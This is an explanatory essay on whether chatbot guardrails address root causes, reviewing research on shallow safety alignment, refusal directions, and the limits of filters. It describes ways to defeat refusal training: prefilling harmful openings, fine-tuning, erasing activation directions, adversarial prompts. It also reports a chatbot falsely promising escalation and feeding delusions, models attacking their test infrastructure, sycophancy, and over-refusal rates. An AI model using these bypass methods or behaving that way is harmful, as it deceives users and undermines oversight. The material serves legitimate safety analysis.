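# Do content guardrails on chatbots address the causes of harmful outputs or only the surface?

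## What are content guardrails, and what would count as an underlying cause?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes a new reply to each message, so nobody can approve its answers in advance. Content guardrails are the measures its makers use to limit what those answers contain. They include refusal training, which teaches the chatbot's underlying model to decline certain requests, automatic filters on what users send and what the model sends back, and scripted safety messages, such as one giving a suicide hotline number. Critics say these measures hide faults in the model or the product and mainly protect the company. Defenders say they measurably reduce harm and can be worth having even if they don't remove its cause.

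Engineers often use "guardrail" more narrowly. *Position* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a language model's inputs or outputs and decides whether and how to act on them. This definition excludes methods that adjust the model itself, such as refusal training. The wider sense suits the dispute better, because critics object to both filters and refusal training on the grounds that the company has taught the chatbot to say no and changed nothing else. But the narrow sense does mark a real difference, because an operator can switch off a filter far more easily than a habit trained into the model.

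### How a chatbot is built

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, divides its safety work into four stages: pre-training, post-training, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards (*Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*, 2025). In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it, and so picks up grammar, chemistry, programming and the way friends or therapists talk. Developers can remove some material first, as OpenAI does with child sexual abuse material, but the model still learns something about most of the subjects people write about, dangerous or not.

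Pre-training teaches a model to continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other models rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Anthropic says its ratings for Claude draw on feedback from people and on data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. Refusal training happens at this stage, as does training for safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. A model trained to give safe completions helps as far as policy allows, perhaps with a partial or general answer, and leaves out the unsafe detail.

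Two further layers shape the chatbot without changing the model. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The other is the product, which includes the app, its memory of past chats, its voices and personas, and its age settings and parental controls. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, adds a policy layer, the rules and review procedures that staff and automated systems apply. Different teams own these layers, and a change that is easy to make in one can be very difficult in another.

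### One message through the stack

Suppose a user writes that she wants to hurt herself. Companies publish only outlines of how their chatbots process such a message, and products differ, so any single description of the process combines details from several products.

The first check can be an input classifier, a separate model that judges whether a message breaks a policy or signals danger before the main model answers. Meta's Llama Guard, one of the tools that Dong and colleagues review, is a language model that sorts inputs and outputs into categories the operator chooses. Newer classifiers read the main model's internal activity instead of the text. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it added such detectors to GPT-5.6 to catch cyber abuse. An input classifier can stop a message or send it elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI was routing conversations with signs of acute distress to models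 it thought would handle them better. Some products skip the language model altogether at this point. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report for the research organisation MITRE, recommends matching high-stakes questions to pre-approved answers.

If the message passes, it reaches the main model together with the system prompt and the earlier conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the model is meant to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer her towards help. Because the main model writes the reply, it can do things a filter cannot, such as ask what happened today. It also has more context than a filter that checks single messages, although OpenAI concedes that the model's safety training can become less reliable as a conversation grows long.

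An output classifier then checks the draft. Its advantage over an input check is that it judges what the model wrote and need not guess where a question is heading. The British government's GOV.UK Chat does this with one extra call to a general-purpose model after it generates an answer. *Output guardrails*, the design record, explains that a single combined check tested well for accuracy and cost less than several separate ones. When a draft fails the check, the system usually takes the crude step of withholding it or replacing it with a stock reply. OpenAI applies stricter blocking for minors and for people who have not logged in, and it admits that some content that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underrated its severity.

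A crisis message appears alongside the model's answer without changing it. On Claude.ai, a classifier scans the conversation for suicidal thoughts, including fictional scenarios about suicide. When it detects them, a banner appears with helplines from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory for more than 170 countries. Anthropic now also offers a short digital safety plan, which the user fills in for when such thoughts return.

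Human review comes last, and few conversations reach it. When Saltz and Leibowicz compared company practices in early 2026, they knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support. That May, OpenAI introduced a partial exception, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user nominates a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree, the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up, without any transcript. A different OpenAI team handles threats against other people, and it can ban accounts and may call the police.

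How much each layer can do depends heavily on how far back it reads. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish between the single message, the whole conversation, several conversations, the account, and signals from outside the service. Filters on single messages are the common minimum. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the safety summaries the company built to work across conversations. These are short factual notes about earlier warning signs that a later chat can use for a limited time. But the best predictor of suicide is a person's history of attempts and self-harm, which most AI systems have no access to.

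### What might lie underneath

An underlying cause is a condition whose removal would prevent the harm even with the guardrail switched off. One harm can have several such causes, so finding one does not rule out the others. There are five main candidates.

The most literal underlying cause is knowledge in the model. A model that never learned how to break into a computer cannot explain it, however cleverly someone asks. But that knowledge is usually worth having. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, and OpenAI wants defenders to use that ability to find and fix the flaws before attackers do.

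Post-training also produces dispositions, some of them unintended. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. A filter can block a particular flattering answer without changing the underlying tendency.

Product design is a separate candidate cause because the same model can be used in very different products. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that memory can personalise support but can also carry a delusion from one chat to the next. Much of the concern is about anthropomorphic design, the choices that make a chatbot seem like a person. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, list eight behaviours worth monitoring. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have a human trait (consciousness, a personal history,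 a body or emotions). In the other four, it says it needs the user to come back, presents itself as better than human relationships, promises to agree whatever the evidence, or helps the user invade someone else's privacy. Some of these behaviours come from training and some from a persona that a product team wrote, so disposition and design are hard to separate in practice.

Business incentives underlie the design. Saltz and Leibowicz note that goals such as keeping a conversation going, or being liked, can conflict with the user's safety. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. OpenAI has said that its goal is not to hold people's attention. The leaked paper is evidence of an ambition, but it does not show that this ambition led to any particular feature. An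 incentive can harm people only through decisions about training or design.

Another underlying cause is the user's circumstances, such as isolation, trauma, a recent loss, depression, or access to a weapon. An affectionate reply that is harmless to one person can deepen another's dependence. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse (2026)* concludes that uniform safeguards will not work for everyone. Chatbot companies can't remove these circumstances, but they can predict that some users will be in them. Saltz and Leibowicz cite data suggesting that up to one in eight American adolescents already turn to chatbots for mental health support.

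### Misuse and harm to the user

People in this debate often conflate two kinds of harm. One is misuse, where the user wants the dangerous output. For example, someone asks for code to break into a hospital's network, the model declines, and the user rewrites the request until it complies. An input that gets a model past its guardrails is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests.

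A chatbot can harm a user through the conversation itself, even when the user isn't seeking anything forbidden. In May 2025 Allan Brooks began a month-long exchange with ChatGPT, which told him that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler analysed the transcripts, over a million words, with Brooks's permission. He reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that when Brooks finally tried to alert OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for internal review.

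Misuse and harm to the user call for different evidence. Akpinar and colleagues observe that an attack has an adversary, a definite criterion of success and an identifiable point of failure, while psychological harm may have none of these. We therefore learn very little about a conversation like Brooks's from knowing that a filter stops 99 of 100 attempts to extract a weapon recipe. The two probably also have different causes, with the model's knowledge playing a large part in misuse, and dispositions and design playing a large part in harm to the user.

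The person who seeks a dangerous output is sometimes also the person it endangers. Saltz and Leibowicz mention the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described using role-play to get around a chatbot's safeguards while he was suicidal.

### Three tests

The simplest way to tell a guardrail from a repair of the underlying cause is to switch the guardrail off and see whether the behaviour comes back. Companies already do a version of this test. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt, and OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it tests the model without system-level safeguards.

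In tests outside ordinary chat, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, where they could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. With no safeguards blocking either model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Assuming the tests were fair (OpenAI designed and ran them), the improvement must be in Astra itself. Refusal training is harder to examine this way because it can't simply be turned off. Researchers have to undo it or get around it, and some suspect they would find shallow alignment, meaning training that mainly changes the first few words of an answer.

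The transfer test is whether a fix carries over to cases it was not built for. A change in the model's disposition should prevent more than the one known jailbreak that a patch stops. When OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. To reduce sycophancy, which can harm the user, Anthropic trained its models on examples of relationship guidance. It found half as much sycophancy in that domain in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6, and improvements in other domains too. This looks more like a repair of an underlying cause than a list of banned phrases does, although Anthropic chose which other domains to measure.

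The compliance test is whether the harm continues through outputs that break no rule. It applies mostly to harm to the user. *Do You Feel Comfortable? (2025)* argues that guardrail classifiers mostly judge surface wording and may miss harm without toxic markers. Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on DelusionEval, a set of multi-turn conversations. The risky behaviours clustered in the same answers and persisted across neighbouring turns far more often than expected by chance, though any one instance might be benign.

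A milder example comes from KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, an October 2026 news report on tests by the watchdog Common Sense Media. The teen version refused explicit sexual role-play, as it should, but kept talking like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. OpenAI disputes the findings because it believes most of the testing took place before parental controls were fully active. A company can always respond to this kind of failure by writing a broader rule, as OpenAI did when it started training ChatGPT to consider earlier distress when reading ordinary-looking requests. Failing the compliance test therefore shows that the present rules miss the harm, but further evidence is needed to show that no workable rule could catch it.

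How much each test matters depends on the measure. A filter fails the removal test by definition, because it doesn't change the model. It is therefore not a repair, but it could still be useful, and the two sides mainly disagree about whether it is.

### The best case on each side

Critics can grant that a filter blocks many bad answers and still object that the underlying fault remains and can cause harm in a conversation nobody anticipated. They also object that a visible safeguard reassures parents and regulators, which reduces the pressure on the company to make expensive changes. Common Sense Media feared that ChatGPT for Teens would create this kind of false confidence. Critics also charge that guardrails serve mainly to limit the company's legal liability.

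Critics can also point to harm that guardrails cause. A clinician would not consider a hotline number a safety plan, and Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis. *CR4T (2026)*, a study of rewriting chatbot answers for adolescents, found that refusals made up a substantially larger share of failures than openly unsafe answers. That result depends on counting refusals as failures, which is the point in dispute, but doing so seems reasonable when the user is a frightened fifteen-year-old.

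William Softky goes further in Fair Observer's *No Guardrails in the Ocean, No Safeguards for AI*. He argues that a roadside barrier works because cars and barriers are both solid, whereas a neural network behaves more like water and finds a way around. This is a good argument that guardrails will let some harmful outputs through, but it gives no indication of how many.

Defenders compare guardrails to seat belts, which are worth having even though they don't prevent crashes or make anyone a better driver. Stanley and Lettie make an engineering version of this argument with the "Swiss cheese model" of safety, in which every layer has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. There is some outside evidence that individual layers hold. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts that represented teenagers and found that it offered crisis resources and held firm when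 testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. Defenders can add that for some causes, guardrails are the only option. Nobody can abolish loneliness before releasing a chatbot, and removing all knowledge of software flaws from one would hinder the people who fix them.

This reply seems right, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the layers fail independently. They may not when the harm is to the user, because a conversation can gradually wear down the model's training without any single message triggering a classifier. The second is that companies won't use guardrails as a reason to put off fixing underlying causes. OpenAI accepts a version of this principle for the monitors that watch for Astra's own misbehaviour, which it says cannot replace good alignment of the model. It is harder to establish whether companies act on the same principle when the fault lies in a chatbot's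 warmth, memory or eagerness to agree, because people also like those features.

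## Does refusal training change the model or only the start of its answers?

Comparing a model before and after refusal training is one way to apply the removal test. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, often publish both a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and a chat model, which has also been post-trained. In several small open models, researchers have found that post-training greatly changes how an answer to a harmful request begins but changes the rest very little. Yet the same kinds of model have an internal signal that an answer is harmful, and this signal lasts long past the opening, even as they continue writing the harmful text.

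### Where the trained and untrained models differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the request and the answer so far. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to find out where in an answer safety training has its effect. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. They then ran these answers through a base model and its chat version and compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every position.

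Their measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position *k* is

$$D_k = \sum_v p_k(v)\,\ln\frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)}$$

Here *p* is the chat model's probability for token *v*, *q* is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Both probabilities are conditional on the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the chat model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

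As an invented example, suppose someone asks how to break into a house, and the model can only refuse or comply. At the first token, the base model refuses with probability 0.10 and complies with probability 0.90, while the chat model refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90), or about 2.22. Now suppose the answer is already ten words into the instructions. The base model continues with probability 0.98 and breaks off to refuse with probability 0.02, while the chat model does so with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence is now about 0.016, less than a hundredth of its value at the first token. This chat model would look very safe in testing because it begins to comply only once in a hundred tries, but after it begins, it behaves almost exactly like the base model, which had no safety training.

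Qi and colleagues found this pattern, which they call shallow safety alignment, in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, small open models from Meta and Google. Llama's chat version began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions.

Even a model with no refusal training can look safe if its answers open with a stock refusal. The base version of Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the harmful instructions it was tested on. Forcing its answers to begin with "I cannot" cut that to 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" cut it to 2.1%. Presumably the base model had learned from ordinary text that people who start a reply this way don't go on to help. Refusal training can therefore make a model score very well on safety tests by making a few opening words likely, without changing anything else.

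The shortcut also works in reverse. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. Further training can also undo refusals quickly. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from Llama's chat model from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the biggest changes were again in the first few tokens. In another experiment, the researchers kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values during this kind of training, and the harmful rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. This is better evidence than the divergence measurements alone, because it shows that most of the refusal behaviour survives when the opening is protected.

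### Training a model to turn back

Ordinary refusal examples consist of a harmful request followed by a refusal. Nobody writing them would naturally include an answer that gives half the instructions for a bomb and then refuses to continue. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer either, because a model that always opens with a refusal never receives a penalty for what it would have written after a worse opening.

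Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They trained Llama's chat model on 256 of these. Half the time they left out the harmful opening, and otherwise it was between 1 and 100 tokens long. They also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with answers the model had given before this training, so that it wouldn't become less useful.

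The training cut the rate of harmful output from 42.1% to 2.8% when five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when forty were supplied. It also helped against attacks that work differently. The success rate of an automated search for adversarial prompts fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI, and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another set of requests. Scores on six benchmarks of general ability hardly changed.

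The training seems to be more than a patch, because its protection carried over to adversarial prompts that were not among the training examples. But this transfer is more limited than it looks. The automated search looks for prompts that make a compliant opening likely, so it exploits much the same weakness that the new examples were built to fix. The model also remained vulnerable to deliberate retraining on harmful data, and Qi and colleagues expect that attackers may adapt.

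### Why the change gathers at the start

Refusal training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer, even though its examples contain whole refusals. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (June 2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues trace this to the base model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. The size of each training correction depends roughly on how far the model's probability for the right next token falls short of 1. In a hypothetical example, the base model gives a refusal opening a probability of 0.10, a shortfall of 0.90. Once it has read "I cannot help with", it might give the right next token a probability of 0.95, a shortfall of only 0.05. The model therefore learns very little from the later tokens, because it could already finish a refusal once given the opening.

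Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for two common kinds of training, assuming that the base model assigns each later token a probability close to 1. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off well below 1. The theorem therefore explains well why the change concentrates early, but not exactly how strongly.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offer a rival explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that the learning signal generally weakens at later positions when these models are trained, because later tokens depend on a longer context and influence fewer subsequent tokens. They compared Llama 3 models and found a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of an answer and about 0.5 later on. The base model's remaining preferences mostly concerned punctuation and formatting.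 Even so, when they reduced those preferences during generation, the success rate of an attack that supplied a four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

Both mechanisms could be at work, but the recovery examples fit the account by Lyu and colleagues somewhat better. Those examples place the refusal up to 100 tokens into an answer, and 256 of them made a large difference, which would be surprising if models learned poorly at later positions. The models learned well from later tokens that they could not already predict.

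If the problem is that a model continues whatever it has started, a harmful passage anywhere in an answer should be able to lead to more harmful output. Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. With a 25-token passage, a Llama model with standard refusal training went on to produce harmful output in 76.6% of cases. Training on recovery examples reduced this to 18.4%, but the rate was still 34.3% with 100-token passages. Lyu and colleagues then trained the model to recover from the most damaging of 32 randomly chosen placements, which lowered the rates to 2.7% and 5.9% respectively. Their method also cut the success of automated prompt search from 34.5% to 2.5%, but it did no better than the earlier method when the harmful text came at the very beginning. Refusal training can evidently affect more than the first few words of an answer, though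 so far it has worked best in the situations that researchers thought to include.

### A direction for refusal inside the model

Other researchers have asked where inside the model a refusal comes from. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is one consistent way for activations to differ. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They averaged each model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They did this at various points in the model and kept the difference that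 controlled refusal best.

Erasing this direction from the models' activations mostly stopped them from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A Gemma model, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction did little damage to the models' other abilities.

Removing the refusal direction nearly switches off refusal training. The harmful answers came back, so the training had left the knowledge behind them in place, which favours the critics. (Developers can try to keep such knowledge out of the training data, but that is a different kind of measure.) The edit didn't always work, however. In one standard test, the edited version of the smallest Llama-2 model gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without its usual system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. The system prompt contains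 safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues found that its wording alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

Refusal also involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Zhao's team reported that under some jailbreaks, a model can stop refusing while its activations still represent the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eleven kinds of refusal have measurably different directions, and that refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks the model can't do. But pushing a model along any of these directions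 had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found now appears to be one large, shared part of the refusal mechanism.

It was unclear why so much of the mechanism lies along one direction until *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, August 2026) connected this to the wording of refusals. Training examples push the model's activations in similar ways if every refusal begins with the same word, and in different ways if the openings vary. Labunets measures this with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of changes uses. For the opening words, stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common one. It is 1 if all the refusals begin with "I", and 8 if eight openings are equally common. If half of the refusals begin with "I", it is 2, however varied the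 other half is.

To test the idea, Labunets trained OLMo-2, an open model with one billion parameters, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Versions of the model used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words for their refusals, and Labunets compared them at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Refusals with more varied openings used more directions, and erasing the single best direction removed fewer of those refusals.

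Labunets tested only one very small model, trained on artificial refusals, and didn't try erasing several directions at once, as a determined attacker might. Labunets also considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence. Still, the results suggest that the stock apology is a common source of both weaknesses. A repeated opening gives training a shortcut at the start of the answer and confines refusal to a narrow part of the model. If that holds for larger models, some of the fragility comes from how developers write refusals, and they could reduce it fairly easily.

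### Three training methods compared

Other training choices matter too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used three methods to train each of three open models, with eight or nine billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, the examples also explain why the request is safe or harmful before giving the decision. In preference optimisation, of which they used a version called ORPO, a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better.

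The table gives their results in percent, and lower is better in every column. WildJailbreak is a set of disguised harmful requests. StrongREJECT mixes direct harmful requests with six kinds of attack. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model declined.

| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
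| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | Supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | With reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | Preference | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | Supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | With reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | Preference | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | Supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
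| | With reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | Preference | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

The Llama model trained by plain imitation complied with nearly half of the disguised requests and refused 59.6% of the harmless prompts. It seems to have learned to react to alarming words, which would explain both failures. Preference training gave the best protection on all three models, but each refused about a third of the harmless prompts. The most precise result came from training Gemma with reasons. That model refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts, but it still complied with 38.6% of the disguised requests.

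The preference-trained models learned from 11,179 prompts and the others from 20,000, so the data may account for part of the difference. The researchers also detected over-refusal by searching answers for stock phrases. When they ran one Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. These problems don't explain the gap between 0.8% and 31.6%, but because of them, small gaps in the table are weak evidence.

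Nguyen and colleagues then looked inside the models for three properties that safety training should produce. Refusal should be spread over many components, so that disabling a few doesn't stop the model from refusing. Pushing a model towards safer behaviour should leave its general ability intact. Developers should be able to correct a mistake in its safety behaviour with a small, local edit. None of the training methods produced all three.

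The Llama models lost much of their general ability when the researchers pushed their activations towards refusal. The supervised version's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 35.5% to zero. The Gemma models kept their scores under the same treatment, but were hard to correct by changing a single component. In the preference-trained version, a change of this kind meant to reduce over-refusal made it worse. A broader push away from refusal lowered over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a marginal rise in successful attacks. The reasoning-trained models were partly correctable, but they write out an explanation before they answer, so every answer takes more computation.

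Some of this conflict seems built in. If many components share the work of refusing, the rest can compensate when one of them changes. That makes it hard for an attacker to remove the refusals and equally hard for a developer to fix a bad one. How much this matters depends on who can edit the model. A company that keeps its model private has good reason to want easy corrections, but the publisher of an open model may prefer to give them up so that other people can't easily remove the refusals.

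Nguyen and colleagues call the result a trilemma, which is a bit strong. They didn't combine reasoning with preference training, and they left out methods that train a model on answers it generates during training. The experiments show that three common methods fall short at one scale, and a better one may well exist.

### A signal of harm that outlasts the refusal

The evidence so far mostly supports the view that refusal training changes only the surface, but a model that fails to refuse may still detect that something is wrong. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would break off a harmful answer partway through. They generated long harmful answers with a GPT model they had deliberately misaligned, then gave other models the first part of these answers, from dozens to thousands of tokens.

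When supplied with 500 tokens of harmful text, the nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 refused only 0.4% of the requests in a standard set called AdvBench. A version trained on recovery examples refused 58.1%, but it refused less often as the supplied text grew longer.

The researchers then inserted the marker that normally marks the start of a model's turn partway through the answer, and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. Gemma refused 90.8% of the requests this way, without any extra training. They also trained a simple detector on the activations at that marker, and it caught 100% of the requests. On open models from several developers, the detection rate stayed close to 100% up to 2,500 tokens into an answer. The detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts.

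The signal that an answer is harmful also survived training that destroyed the refusals. After 1,000 steps of ordinary further training on Gemma, the detector still caught over 99% of harmful answers that were 100 tokens long. After training on harmful examples, it caught about 90%.

The detector's accuracy shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The researchers trained the detector on hundreds of thousands of labelled samples, and a detector can find patterns that have no influence on what a model writes. The inserted marker is better evidence that the model uses the information, because the model itself produced the refusal. But this result is also compatible with shallow alignment. Refusal training always takes place just after that marker, so inserting it may recreate the one position where the model learned to refuse. If so, Zhang and colleagues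 made a shallow habit work at any point in an answer by repeatedly returning the model to that position.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of alignment is superficial. They froze all of a base Llama-2 model except its final layer, which turns the model's last activations into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. Whatever the base model gained this way must be superficial, in the sense that it only changes which words the model chooses, because the earlier layers had not changed.

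The measured rate of unsafe answers to direct harmful questions fell from 66% to zero, the same as in the full chat model. Toxic output also disappeared. However, the altered model recovered on average only 58% of the chat model's improvement in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial knowledge makes up much of alignment but is "not the whole story".

That conclusion helps defenders of refusal training less than it might seem. The deeper changes appeared in mathematics and truthfulness, while a change to the final layer reproduced the entire measured gain in safety. But the safety test was an easy set of plain harmful questions, with no attempt to get around the training, so a model could pass with a stock apology. A harder test might have revealed deeper changes in the chat model.

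In the same experiment, the retrained layer could react only to what the frozen layers passed on to it, yet it learned to refuse harmful questions while still attempting arithmetic. The base model's activations must therefore have already distinguished the two, at least for requests as different as these. Nguyen and colleagues also found signs that models pick up concepts of harm in pre-training. Together, these findings suggest that refusal training mostly connects refusal to representations of harm that the model already has. That connection is weak in the models whose internals researchers have studied, but training on recovery examples can strengthen it.

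### How far this applies to deployed chatbots

Most of these experiments used models with one to nine billion parameters, and several used Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, but Nguyen and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold at larger scales.

Direct evidence from commercial models is limited, but Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. When its answer began with 100 tokens of harmful text, it refused less than 25% of the time. They consider Claude's alignment unusually deep, and it did keep refusing for longer than many open models, whose refusal rates fell below 10% after 25 tokens. These included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which reasons before it answers. Inserting the turn marker restored Claude's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. So in 2025 shallow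 alignment was still a problem in models far more capable than Llama 2, although it could take a longer harmful opening to expose it.

Newer training may have changed the model more than earlier refusal training did. Safe completions, for instance, give a model responses other than a stock apology, and if Labunets is right about stock openings, that variety could make the behaviour harder to remove. But nobody has published a before-and-after comparison that would settle this for the largest commercial models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

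The attacks also apply only partly to ordinary chat apps. Erasing the refusal direction requires access to a model's internals. Supplying the start of its answer requires control over the text it continues from, which an ordinary chat app doesn't give its users. People who download an open model have both, so refusal training is a very weak barrier for them. Everyone else has to work through the prompt, which is harder but can exploit the same weaknesses. Arditi and colleagues found that one type of adversarial prompt suppresses the refusal direction. Commercial chatbots also usually have classifiers that can block a harmful draft before it reaches the user.

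All of these experiments concern misuse. Refusals that held throughout an answer would probably not have helped Allan Brooks, who wasn't asking for anything forbidden.

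## How much can input and output filters catch?

When refusal training fails, filters can still stop harmful text that a jailbroken model has begun to write. Computer scientists have proved that no filter can perfectly enforce certain kinds of rules, but their proofs don't show how often real filters fail. Companies have worked hardest on blocking help with biological and chemical weapons. Experts now need many hours to break the best of these filters, which block very few ordinary requests. Protection against other kinds of misuse is much less consistent.

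### When a perfect filter can exist

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, treat a filter as a program that reads a prompt and the model's output, then blocks or passes the output. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, *B*. A perfect filter, or "exact guard", blocks every output in *B* and passes all others. A filter can easily meet the first requirement alone by blocking everything, or the second alone by passing everything.

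Their Theorem 1 concerns a model that can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and the right random choices. An exact guard exists for such a model if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always finish and correctly determine, for any text, whether the policy forbids it.

Half of the proof is immediate. If such an algorithm exists, a guard can run it on each output and block whatever it marks as forbidden. For the other half, suppose someone has built an exact guard *F*, and take any text *w*. The guard has to be right only about outputs the model could actually give to the prompt in question, so the proof first finds a suitable prompt. It tries every combination of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces *w*. This search always ends, because the model can produce every text. If π(*w*) is the prompt it finds, and 1 means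 "block", then

$$F(\pi(w), w) = 1 \iff w \in B$$

The search and the guard together make an algorithm that decides the policy. So if no algorithm can decide a policy, nobody can build an exact guard for it, even with a language model.

For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

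A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can scan the text for each phrase. A ban on effects can be undecidable. Suppose the policy forbids any program that would delete a user's files when run, and suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program is forbidden. For any program *P*, we can write a new program that simulates *P* and deletes the files if the simulation finishes. The new program is forbidden exactly when *P* eventually finishes, so the algorithm could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. The policy becomes decidable if it bans only programs that delete files within their first million steps, because a guard can run each program in isolation for a million steps and watch what it does.

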